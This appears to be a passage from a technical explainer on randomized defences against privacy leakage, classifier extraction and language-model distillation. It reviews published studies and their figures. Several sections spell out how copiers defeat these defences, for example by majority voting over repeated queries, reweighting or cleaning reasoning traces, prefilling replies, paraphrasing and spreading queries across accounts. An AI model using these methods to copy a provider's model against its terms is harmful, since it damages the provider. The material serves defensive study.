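| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

Smoothing with σ = 0.1 reduced attack success to 4%. The attack makes small changes to an image and checks which ones change the label. Smoothing makes these changes less informative, while the occasional wrong labels from randomized response barely affect the attack.

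The comparison with DP-SGD provides little evidence about differential privacy, because ε was above three million in every run. The inversion result also lacks a proof, because the guarantee covers a single label and an inversion attack collects many. Jin and colleagues used the attack's recommended settings, so an attacker who made larger changes to each image might do better.

The result also doesn't show that Robust Privacy would hide Jane's record. In the face model, each class was one person. In a diagnostic model, a class might be pneumonia, and a successful inversion would reveal what a typical pneumonia patient looks like, which is a general pattern. Jin and colleagues didn't test membership inference, but they did test distillation, which the method isn't designed to prevent.

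### Testing a defence that has no proof

The amount of noise means little without a limit on how much one record can change the output. PATE's noise protects Jane because her record can change only one vote and every answer counts against a privacy budget. The same noise added to a logit would guarantee nothing without a limit on how far her record could move that logit. Without both a limit and a budget, a defence can only be judged by the attacks it has withstood.

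Those attacks are often too weak. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr criticize the common practice of reporting an attack's average success rate. Suppose a defence leaves an attacker guessing at random whether each of 999 patients was in the training data, but reveals with certainty whether Jane was. The attack is right 50.05% of the time on average, so the defence looks nearly perfect.

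They recommend measuring leakage for the most exposed records. Finding those can take a lot of computation, so they add artificial records that are especially easy to memorize, such as images with the wrong label. They also adapt the attack to each defence, which can matter a great deal. On Mattern and colleagues' film reviews, the older word-by-word noise seemed to work well until the attacker trained on noisy text.

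Under these stricter tests, the informal defences that Aerni and colleagues examined leaked about ten times as much as earlier evaluations had suggested. None protected the training data as well as DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, even though its ε was too large to guarantee anything. This may be because DP-SGD clips every record's gradient even when it adds little noise, which limits Jane's influence at each step of training. For a hospital that can't accept the accuracy loss of a strong guarantee, weakly private training is therefore a sensible baseline for judging any noise it plans to add to the answers.

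## Can random labels stop a classifier from being copied?

So far, the noise has been meant to protect patients. A hospital that charges for diagnoses also wants to protect the rule its model uses to turn symptoms into a diagnosis. To copy a classifier's rule, a rival has to find its *decision boundary*, the line or surface where the model's answer changes from one label to another. The hospital could make the boundary harder to find by deliberately giving some wrong labels.

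Randomized response is badly suited to preventing copying because it hides individual answers but reveals the general pattern, which is what the model's owner wants to keep secret. The noise also harms honest users most. A doctor who asks about one patient gets a single answer and can't correct any error in it, while a rival who sends thousands of queries can average the errors out.

### Learning from wrong answers

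Suppose a model labels patients ill if a blood value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a secret cutoff. A rival can query 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After ten queries, the rival knows the cutoff to within 0.001. Learning it that precisely from randomly chosen patients would take roughly 1,000 patients.

If the hospital flips 40% of its answers at random, a wrong answer can send the search in the wrong direction. But the rival can ask each question about 130 times and take the majority answer, which is right 99% of the time. The search then takes about 1,300 queries and has a 90% chance of getting every step right.

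Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, show that this works for any classifier that a rival could copy without noise. Learning from queries that the learner chooses is called *active learning*, and any active learning method that can invent its own queries is also a way to copy a model. Suppose such a method needs q queries without noise and fails with probability β. If the interface flips each answer with probability at most ρ, and ρ is below 1/2, then repeating and voting takes

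8q · ln(q/β) / (1 − 2ρ)²

queries and fails with probability at most 2β.

Other methods vary their queries instead of repeating them, which is cheaper. For a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of d measurements with a cutoff, a rival can get within an error of ε′ using about

d/(1 − 2ρ)² · log(1/ε′)

labels, ignoring smaller factors. The same square appears in the error of Warner's survey, where 2p − 1 equals 1 − 2ρ. The table shows how much it multiplies the rival's work.

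| Answers flipped | Queries needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 48% | 625 times |
| 50% | no number is enough |

Even if the model is always right, honest users get wrong answers 40% of the time in the third row and 48% in the fourth, so the hospital would ruin its service long before it made copying impossible.

In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' largest test, on images of handwritten digits with 64 measurements each, copying a linear classifier took 900 queries without noise and 36,546 with 40% of the answers flipped. That is about 41 times as many queries, compared with 25 times by the formula, but the comparison is inexact because the two attacks used different algorithms and the formula leaves out some factors. At the price Amazon charged per query, the cost rose from 9 cents to $3.65.

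Having more than two labels can make things worse for the hospital. Suppose there are 100 possible diagnoses, and 90% of the time the hospital gives a wrong one, chosen uniformly at random from the 99 wrong ones. A doctor who asks once will usually be misled. But the right diagnosis still comes up 10% of the time and each wrong one only about 0.9%, so a rival who repeats the query will soon see which is right.

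### Noise that depends on the query

Flipping labels at a constant rate fails because the true label is always the more likely answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore recommend making the noise depend on the query. For some queries, the wrong label is then at least as likely as the right one, and a majority vote no longer helps. The hospital could concentrate this noise near the decision boundary, where many copying methods send most of their queries. Most real patients may be further away.

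A 2014 design by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues learns a family of accurate linear classifiers and picks one at random to answer each query. The classifiers agree on typical cases and disagree near the decision boundary. In tests, the answers to queries chosen by an active learning method were wrong about half the time on average, and the best active learning methods failed to copy the model.

A much simpler method succeeded. The rival queries random points in all directions, adds up the points labelled positive, subtracts those labelled negative and uses the direction of the total as the copy's weights. Answers far from the boundary are reliable and dominate the total, while the errors near it mostly average out. Getting the copy to within an error of 0.1, an angle of about six degrees, took at most 10,000 queries, which would cost $1. An error of 0.001 took about ten million queries, or $1,000.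 The defence made precise copying far more expensive but not impossible.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues still think noise that depends on the query is the most promising approach, but they suspect that a service may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent copying.

### Flipping labels near the boundary

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) adds a "boundary differentially private layer" to a finished model with two possible labels. The layer flips labels only in a zone within Δ of the decision boundary. A neural network's boundary has no simple formula, so the layer tests whether a query is in the zone by changing its measurements one at a time by Δ in each direction. If the model's label changes, the query is in the zone. For a query with 113 measurements, this can take 226 extra runs of the model.

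The guarantee concerns pairs of queries in the zone. Let y₁ and y₂ be their true labels and A(y₁) and A(y₂) the labels that the user sees. Then

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε.

With a small ε, the two answers barely help a rival tell whether the boundary runs between the queries. This ε is unrelated to the privacy of any patient's record, so a model with this protection could still reveal who was in its training data.

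To meet the guarantee, the layer flips each label in the zone with probability

1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε).

This is 46.5% at ε = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments, and 16% at ε = 1. Like RAPPOR, the layer also stores each randomized answer and reuses it if the query is repeated.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on logistic regressions and small neural networks that classify mushrooms as poisonous or edible or predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The attack used up to 20,000 queries, searching for the boundary along lines between differently labelled points. With Δ = 1/8, the layer lowered the copy's agreement with the original on queries in the zone by up to 12 percentage points. Agreement in the zone was also 5 to 7 points lower than when labels were flipped everywhere at a rate that gave the copy the same overall agreement.

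The layer also changed the answers honest users received. In three of the four tests, it changed somewhat less than 20% of answers, and in the fourth it changed more. So it could alter nearly a fifth of a service's answers to make a copy 12 points worse in one region.

Zheng, Ye and colleagues, in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, later extended the method to more than two labels and defended a similar trade-off. In one case, a rival needed 15,000 queries to raise a copy's agreement with the original model from 90% to 97%, and the layer cancelled that gain by changing 11% of the answers. They argue that this favours the model's owner because the rival has wasted so many queries. But a hospital might not accept wrong diagnoses in 11% of cases to keep a rival's copy at 90% agreement.

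The layer did less against attacks on image classifiers. The rival used unrelated pictures from ImageNet to query networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. When the rival picked pictures at random, the layer lowered the copies' agreement by only 1.5 points, because few of the pictures were near a boundary. When the attack favoured pictures near a boundary, agreement fell by 4 points for digits and 2.7 for photographs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their way of detecting the zone may be unreliable for images, which have thousands of input values.

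### More queries

Zheng and colleagues found that agreement stopped rising within 20,000 queries and concluded that the layer limits copying however many queries a rival sends. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020), Yan, Li and colleagues point out that the limit on agreement in those experiments could be close to 90%, which may be enough for a rival.

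They also attacked the layer by sending each query many times and averaging the answers. With ε = 1, their copies agreed with the original classifier on more than 80% of test cases in all four datasets, close to the result without protection. But this setting flips only 16% of labels in the zone, far fewer than in the original experiments. The attack also needs a new random answer each time a query is repeated, whereas the original design returns the stored answer.

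Two surveys report the result differently. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) lists the layer as broken by this attack. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) describes a new attack that the layer can't withstand without stored answers. This narrower claim fits the design better.

Storing answers doesn't make the layer secure, though, because slightly changed queries get new random answers, as with Diffix. The most common answer to about 1,100 slightly different queries on the same side of the boundary would be the right label 99% of the time, even with 46.5% of labels flipped. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers only two answers at a time and doesn't limit what many answers reveal together.

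The result for varied queries applies directly to a linear classifier, since no label is flipped more than 46.5% of the time. At ε = 0.01, 1/(1 − 2ρ)² is about 200, so a rival needs roughly 200 times as many labels as without noise. For small ε the factor is about 2/ε, so halving ε only doubles the number of labels the rival needs.

The zone's shape also reveals the boundary. A rival who moves along a line and sends a few similar queries at each point will see consistent answers outside the zone and mixed answers inside it. If the boundary is straight, it crosses the line exactly halfway between the points where the mixed answers begin and end, so the rival can find it without working out any true labels in the zone. The attack in the original experiments didn't use this or average out the noise, which may be why its copies stopped improving.

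### When a coin flip does hide the rule

As in Warner's survey, a flip probability of exactly 1/2 leaves no information in the answers, so the hospital could use it to hide part of the boundary. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) evaluate this defence in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*. They score every combination of attack and defence on two measures: how often honest users get the model's true answer, and how often the rival's copy agrees with the original. A good defence keeps the first high and the second low.

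Suppose 20% of queries fall in a region where the interface picks one of two labels by coin flip. Honest users then get the wrong label for 10% of all queries. A second classifier that matches the original everywhere else but gives the opposite label throughout the region would fit the interface's answers just as well as the original, however many queries a rival sends. A rival with no other information has to guess which classifier is the original, so its copy is either perfect or wrong on 20% of queries. On average it is wrong on 10%, the same as for honest users.

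This does keep the information secret, but the hospital withholds as much from its customers as from its rival. The proof also makes two assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the rival has no other information. With even a few correctly labelled cases from the region, the rival could tell which of the two classifiers is right.

The proof also assumes that the opposite classifier is a plausible model of the same type. If the zone covers both sides of a straight boundary, reversing the labels inside it produces four alternating bands, which no linear classifier can represent. The proof therefore doesn't cover a logistic regression protected by the boundary layer, even if the labels in the layer are perfectly random.

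Xian and colleagues nevertheless treat the boundary layer as an example of their coin-flip defence. They note that as the number of queries grew to 20,000 in the original experiments, the results moved towards 80% for both honest users and copies, as their theory predicts. They give the flip probability as 48%, which would multiply a rival's work by 625, but the formula they quote gives 46.5%, which would multiply it by 200. Both figures are below 50%, and they prove in their appendix that a rival with unlimited data can copy the model exactly if every label's flip probability is below 50%. So the results probably wouldn't keep matching the theory if the rival sent many more than 20,000 queries and used them well.

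Their framework also has cases that favour the defender. In one simulation, a rival chose its queries badly, so nearly all of them had the same label. A distortion that changed 2% of honest users' answers left the copy wrong on 10% of cases. But in tests on telling handwritten 2s from 8s, where the rival optimized its queries against a list of possible defences, the copy did better than the honest users in almost every test. The optimization was designed to favour the rival, so these results don't show what an ordinary attack would achieve, but a determined rival could do something similar.

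### What copying costs

Noise light enough to keep the service usable mostly just slows copying, so a hospital could save the heaviest noise for users who seem to be copying. Yan and colleagues propose estimating how much each user has learned and adding more noise as that estimate grows. In their tests, this kept copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%, compared with more than 80% under the boundary layer. They say the method mainly slows the attack and doesn't remove the threat.

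A rival with many accounts could stay below the threshold on each one. Zheng and colleagues warn that counting all users' queries together would solve this but create false alarms and eventually force the service to shut down. A busy hospital service could reach the threshold through legitimate queries alone.

Raising the price of copying a model can still be worthwhile. An increase from 9 cents to $3.65 won't deter a rival from copying a linear model, but multiplying the cost of a much larger job by 40 might make it cheaper to collect and label new data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave the analysis of deep neural networks open, so the same multiples may not apply to them. The hospital would also need to make copying more expensive than labeling new data without giving so many wrong answers that doctors stopped using its classifier.

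## Can altered sampling stop a language model from being distilled?

In February 2026 Anthropic reported large campaigns to distill its models through many accounts at once, and in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

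The most useful part of a chatbot's reply to a rival who wants to distill it is often the *reasoning trace*, the working that the model writes out before its final answer, because a student model can learn from it how to break a problem into steps. Flipping a classifier's labels mostly just increases the number of queries needed to copy it, but a chatbot's owner has more options. A reply contains hundreds of random choices, and many different replies can be equally correct, so the owner might find some that serve users well but make poor training data for a student.

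### Tilting the draw

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, still draw each token at random but tilt the odds towards tokens that should harm a student. The model picks token v with probability proportional to

exp( ln p(v)/t + λΔ(v) ).

Here p(v) is the normal probability of token v, t is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0 this is ordinary sampling. Δ(v) estimates how much worse a student would do on a chosen test, such as a set of maths problems, after training on v. A positive Δ makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

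The owner can't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small open model as a stand-in. Training the stand-in on every possible next token and retesting it each time would take far too long, so Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. They compute once which small change to the stand-in's weights would raise its error on the test fastest, and save a second copy with that change. Then

Δ(v) ≈ [ln p_worse(v) − ln p_stand-in(v)] / h,

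where h is the size of the change. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original does, then training on that token pushes a student in the same bad direction. For very small changes the two effects are mathematically equal. Each step of a reply therefore needs only one run of each copy, however large the vocabulary.

Suppose the next token could be "so", "then" or "fiber", with normal probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and Δ values of −1, 0 and 2. With λ = 1 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 32%, 57% and 11%. In one published trace, about a painter's sales, the model wrote "fiber" several times, digressed about XML requests and then solved the problem correctly.

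The tests used a teacher with seven billion weights, and a stand-in and a student with three billion each, from different model families. Savani and colleagues compared their method, antidistillation sampling, with raising the temperature. Raising the temperature made the traces harmful to the student (worse than no distillation at all) only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems when its traces became harmful. The undefended teacher solves nearly 90%, so with this defense honest users would get about three wrong answers in ten instead of one.

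The tilt is a bias that stays the same each time a question is asked, so a copier can't average it away by repeating the question. A thousand replies would only give a more exact picture of the tilted model. As one of their controls, Savani and colleagues shuffled the Δ values among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which turns the tilt into neutral noise of the same size. The method offers nothing like a privacy guarantee, because it depends on a guess about what will hurt a student that the owner has never seen.

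### Copiers who clean up

The original test assumed a passive copier that asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test at ETH Zurich with the same models and the same 5,231 school maths questions, but with more active copiers. It describes a copier by the number of questions it has, the number of queries it may send and what the interface lets it control. The researchers tried five strengths of the defence, all mild enough for the teacher to stay at least 70% accurate. At the strong end of that range, the original method had lowered the student's accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

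Much of that effect disappeared when the researchers deleted repeated passages from the replies before training. This took no extra queries, and at every strength the student became more accurate than it was without distillation. Several other ways of tidying the text also helped, though one made things worse. Doubling the number of queries, so that the copier could ask again after a wrong answer, restored almost all of the student's accuracy at the three mildest strengths.

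The stronger settings needed more queries, but Libon and colleagues make a good case for allowing them. A defence that spoils answers forces honest users to retry as well. If the copier may send as many queries per question as an honest user would need to get a correct answer, the student recovers almost completely at the stronger settings too. So a provider can't fix the problem by limiting queries, unless it also stops its customers from working around the damage it has done. (The researchers interpolated this result from the query budgets they tested.)

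A copier can't remove the bias from a sample by averaging, but can still select useful outputs from it. Selection works well in maths, where the copier can check the final answer. It would be harder with letters to patients or legal advice, which the experiment didn't cover.

Some services let users fix the first words of a reply. Using this feature raised the student's accuracy by about five points, and with enough queries it brought the student almost back to normal across the whole range. The tilt changes the outcome mostly where the teacher's next word is uncertain, and a fixed beginning reduces that uncertainty. Anthropic removed the feature from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offered it.

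### Both sides can tilt

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, explain why such defences are weaker than they look. Let v(x, y) be the value to a student of training on reply y to question x. The teacher wants to release replies with a low value without moving too far from its normal ones. The student wants to concentrate on the valuable replies, but can only choose among those it has received. With a limit on how far each side may move, the best responses are

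teacher: π_released(y) ∝ π_normal(y) · e^(−λv)

student: π_effective(y) ∝ π_released(y) · e^(ηv),

where each π is a probability distribution over replies to the same question, and λ and η set how strongly each side tilts. Antidistillation sampling approximates the teacher's formula.

The two tilts have the same form and opposite signs. A student whose value estimates matched the teacher's exactly, with η set equal to λ, would cancel the defence and recover the normal distribution. In practice, the student has a limited number of replies and only a rough estimate of their value, so it can't undo the defence completely.

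Allouah and colleagues also derived a cheaper defence, called *product of experts*. It treats a reply as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than a small stand-in model does. The teacher's formula then becomes

π_released ∝ π_normal^(1−λ) · π_stand-in^λ.

If λ is 0.65, and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% while the stand-in gives them 50% each, the released probabilities are about 68% and 32%. Product of experts only makes the teacher's output more like a weaker model's. It doesn't protect private data, unlike PMixED, which also mixes two models' predictions.

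In the tests, one student model trained on all the traces equally, and another gave more weight to the traces that seemed most useful. Neither sent extra queries. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Task | Sampling | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
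| GSM8K | Antidistillation | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH | Ordinary | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

The weighting did not help on ordinary traces, so the recovery in the other rows comes from undoing the defence rather than from a better training method. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers accuracy by five points for honest users and by about the same amount for the student trained with reweighting. That is a poor trade-off for the provider, and reweighting is close to the least a serious copier would do.

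Discarding traces with strange characters or long repetitions helped much less than weighting in these tests, raising the plain student's accuracy by 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling. Libon and colleagues removed only the repeated parts and kept the rest of each trace, which may be why their clean-up recovered much more.

Antidistillation sampling is also sensitive to the choice of stand-in. When Allouah and colleagues swapped the stand-in for a model half the size and left λ unchanged, the teacher's accuracy under this sampling fell to 21%. Retuning λ fixed this, but a provider would have to retune it for every model it releases.

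### The same dice for every account

All of these methods worsen the replies that honest users get. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LADS that avoids this. A model's reply depends on the question and on random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Normally every request gets a fresh seed. LADS instead groups questions by meaning, counts how many from each group an account has asked, and computes the seed from only the group and the count.

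If 50 accounts each ask their third question about quadratic equations, LADS gives them all the same seed, and those that use the same wording get the same reply. A single account never gets the same seed twice. Its owner sees independent replies with exactly the normal probabilities and can't tell that anything has changed. Unlike the fixed noise in RAPPOR and Diffix, LADS lets a single user sample as usual and removes the benefit of using several accounts.

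Diao and colleagues first analyse the simplest case, with no questions at all, in which a rival has K accounts and each requests T outputs. The t-th output is the same for every account. The student's average training loss is then

(1/KT) Σ_k Σ_t ℓ(x_t) = (1/T) Σ_t ℓ(x_t),

where ℓ(x_t) is the student's loss on the t-th output. The rival has paid for KT outputs and received K copies of T outputs. A standard theorem limits the gap between a student's loss on its n independent training examples and its loss on new ones:

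gap ≤ 2R_n + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

R_n measures how easily that kind of student can fit pure noise, and it typically shrinks as 1/√n. B is the largest possible loss, and δ here is the chance that the limit fails. The limit shrinks as 1/√(KT) under ordinary sampling, where n is KT, but only as 1/√T under LADS, where n is T.

With 50 accounts and 20,000 outputs each, B = 1 and δ = 5%, the second term is 0.0012 under ordinary sampling and 0.0087 under LADS, which is √50, or about 7, times as large. Opening more accounts doesn't help the rival. To bring the term back down to 0.0012, it would have to send 50 times as many requests from each account, which takes longer and is easier to notice. The theorem gives an upper limit on the gap and doesn't prove that the student will do that badly, although Diao and colleagues point out that limits of this type are usually close to the actual gap.

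Real users ask different questions, and then the result weakens. If the rival's questions fall into N groups, the limit becomes

2R_(NT) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2NT)) + 2L_ℓ(1 + L_G)r + BN√(ln(2N/δ)/(2KT)).

The first two terms now shrink as 1/√(NT), so the defence has a proven advantage only if the rival has many more accounts than its questions have groups. In the third term, r is the greatest distance in meaning between a question and the centre of its group, and L_G and L_ℓ limit how quickly the teacher's output and the student's loss can change as the question changes. L_G is unlikely to be low for text, because altering one word in a question can change an early token of the reply, and everything after it may then be different, even with the same random numbers.

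The theorem gives no useful bound for the paper's own language experiments, which used 7,500 groups for each set of maths problems and roughly 75,000 replies. With those numbers, the last term alone is about 69 times the largest possible loss.

The experiments still show an effect. The teacher, a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, answered ten wordings of each question. To imitate imperfect grouping, wordings in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

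| Test | Student | Before | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

(The paper's text reports smaller gains on GSM8K than its table, but the gains in the table match the accuracies.) The rival keeps more than half of the gain from distillation in every row. That is still a better result than antidistillation sampling achieved against an active copier, and a user with one account loses nothing.

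In the image experiments, protection depended heavily on grouping requests correctly. Diao and colleagues had 50 simulated accounts request a million pictures from a large image model, and mixed shared noise with fresh noise in different proportions. They scored the student by how far its pictures were from real ones, so a higher score meant a worse student. Under ordinary sampling it scored 8.5. With 70% shared noise and 70% of requests in the right group, it scored 9.2, which is hardly any protection. With both at 90% it scored 21.1, and with both at 100% it scored 29.8.

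LADS also assumes that a rival spreads similar questions over many accounts without realizing that this matters. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a rival who worked out the grouping could keep similar questions on one account and get independent replies again. They expect this to be difficult but don't claim it's impossible. A rival copying general ability rather than one skill touches many more groups and loses less. The method can also hurt honest people with several accounts, such as researchers testing a model at scale, and Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access.

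### Bad style for suspected copiers

Another way to spare honest users is to alter only the replies that go to copiers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, published in November, do this by changing the teacher's writing style. For each style they collect normal and styled replies to the same 200 questions and take the average difference in the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Adding that difference back while the model writes pushes it towards the style:

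x′ = x + α‖x‖v̂,

where x is the activation, v̂ is the difference scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength.

The method uses four styles: informal scratch notes, an irrelevant digression, a wrong attempt followed by a correction, and thick jargon, such as calling a wallet "a cutaneous repository". A secret key and details of the request determine which style each reply gets, so that the copier can't learn to recognize a single pattern. The method slowed the teacher by 18%, while antidistillation sampling took more than three times as long as normal in the same test.

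The damage to students was modest. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by between 9% and just over 11% for three of the four students, and by 6% to 7% for the strongest. Digressions alone reduced one small student's accuracy by up to 32%, so a provider could get more protection by using the most harmful styles more often. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

The larger problem is that Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume a detector that can tell copiers from customers. They did test what happens if it misses some. When the system altered half of the training replies or fewer, the students did about as well as with no defence, and the damage became pronounced only at 75%. A copier who looks like a customer half the time would therefore lose almost nothing. Copiers do try to avoid notice. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of sending queries through third-party services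 that disguised their source.

The detector's false positives could be worse than its misses. Because the defence is meant to be secret, a doctor who was wrongly flagged would get digressions and false starts without any warning. Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave this problem to future work.

A copier who notices the odd style can also have another model rewrite the replies. A simple paraphrasing program didn't help the students, but an open model with 14 billion weights made the traces easy to learn from again. Replies in some of the most disruptive styles even became better teaching material after rewriting, probably because those styles had made them longer and more detailed.

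### Sending less

A provider can also send less text without changing the sampling. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared this with several ways of changing finished replies, though not with antidistillation sampling. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 replies exactly as received. The table shows the strongest version of each defence. The last column gives the share of maths problems that honest users would see answered correctly.

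| Change to the replies | Student's maths | Student's code | Student's conversation (1–10) | Users' maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78% |
| Free paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 13% |

Of the alterations tested, paraphrasing is the closest to neutral noise, and it gave the teacher model no protection. Wrong answers harmed honest users far more than they harmed the student model. Removing the reasoning was the only change that gave substantial protection, and it did so only in maths.

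The last row is suspicious because deleting the working from a finished reply shouldn't change its final answer, yet the teacher's maths accuracy dropped from 78% to 13%. The deletion step probably lost or damaged many of the answers. If so, the student was learning from answers that were bad as well as stripped of their working, and the result exaggerates both the protection and the teacher's loss of accuracy. The student was also already a capable model, so it may have had little to learn from this teacher, which would leave little gain for any defence to prevent.

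A similar thing seems to have happened with a defence by Ma and colleagues that rewrites reasoning traces. They reported that it cut a student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's accuracy rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten traces that Ma and colleagues had released and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to two, so the defence had mostly removed the reasoning.

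In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) try to remove less of the reasoning trace. Their system uses the teacher's attention to find the sentences that later steps depend on most, then deletes some of them after the teacher has finished. It starts with sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work, because they contain few facts or calculations. The final answer doesn't change, and the method adds no nonsense that a copier could filter out. They report that this hindered distillation for several student models. But users would also lose sentences that could explain why the model changed its approach halfway through.

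Commercial providers mostly use summaries. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic began summarizing with Claude 4. Hartman and colleagues warn that a summary can introduce false statements and hide important steps. A student model can also still learn a lot from summaries. Allouah and colleagues trained a small model on the outputs of three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It solved 52% to 55% of GSM8K problems, compared with 3% after training on questions and answers alone. Training on summaries helped less than training on full reasoning, but the improvement was still clear. Allouah and colleagues also cite a 2026 method by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov that trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers.

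Many providers have also stopped returning token probabilities, which makes ordinary sampling a little more protective. A copier who sees only sampled tokens needs about 900 samples at a single point in the text to estimate a 10% probability with a standard error of one percentage point. The old interfaces returned the number directly. Withholding the probabilities inconveniences few users, but it doesn't stop distillation, because a student can learn from the text alone, as all the students in these experiments did.

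Someone distilling a model can reweight, clean up or resample outputs that have a tilt or an odd style, but can't do this to reasoning that never leaves the provider's servers. The provider still has to send what its customers pay for, though. In Jiang's test, removing the reasoning did nothing to protect the teacher's programming skill. Jiang suggests that a finished program already contains the logic of its solution, so a student can learn from it without any explanation.

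## Which kinds of knowledge can randomness withhold?

A provider may want its model to keep answering questions but withhold specific knowledge, such as a patient's illness, the text of a novel or the steps for making something dangerous. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the answers, so whether it can withhold a piece of knowledge depends on how many records contain it.

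### Counting the copies

Take two datasets that differ in k records instead of one, and change the first into the second one record at a time. Each step can multiply the probability of an output by e^ε and add δ. After k steps,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

Under *group privacy*, ε adds up across the records that contain a fact. If ε is 1 for each record and a fact appears in 1,000 of them, the fact has an ε of 1,000, which lets someone's odds change by a factor of about 10^434. Keeping the total at 1 would require an ε of 0.001 per record. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) divides ε the same way for people who write several sentences.

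That paper leaves δ unchanged, but the δ term grows much faster than kε. For a sequence that occurs seven times in VaultGemma's training data, the formula raises δ from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.00002. At 13 copies, the δ term passes 1 and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. A tighter analysis of VaultGemma's noise might raise this 13-copy threshold somewhat.

The table applies the rule to four kinds of knowledge, with ε = 1 per record and a negligible δ. It assumes that a model without the novel would choose among about 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

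| Knowledge | Chance of output without the records | Records | Highest chance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane's diagnosis | 10% | 1 | 27% |
| A ten-digit phone number | 1 in 10 billion | 10 | 0.0002% |
| The same phone number | 1 in 10 billion | 24 | 100% |
| A 50-token passage from a famous novel | 1 in 10^65 | 150 | 100% |
| How to read a heart trace | low | thousands | 100% |

Jane's diagnosis is the case that differential privacy handles best, because the guarantee protects the record's contents as well as the fact that it was used. The weaker guarantee in the canary experiment protects only the latter, so a system could hide which records it was using and still print the secret half the time.

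The phone number is harder to withhold. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that private information in text doesn't stay within one person's records, and may concern someone who contributed no data. Protecting all of a user's data together can do no more for that user than leaving the data out. If an angry acquaintance posts Jane's number on 24 websites, leaving out everything Jane wrote wouldn't help her. She still has as much reason to want the number hidden, but counting the pages it appears on can't distinguish it from a pizzeria's.

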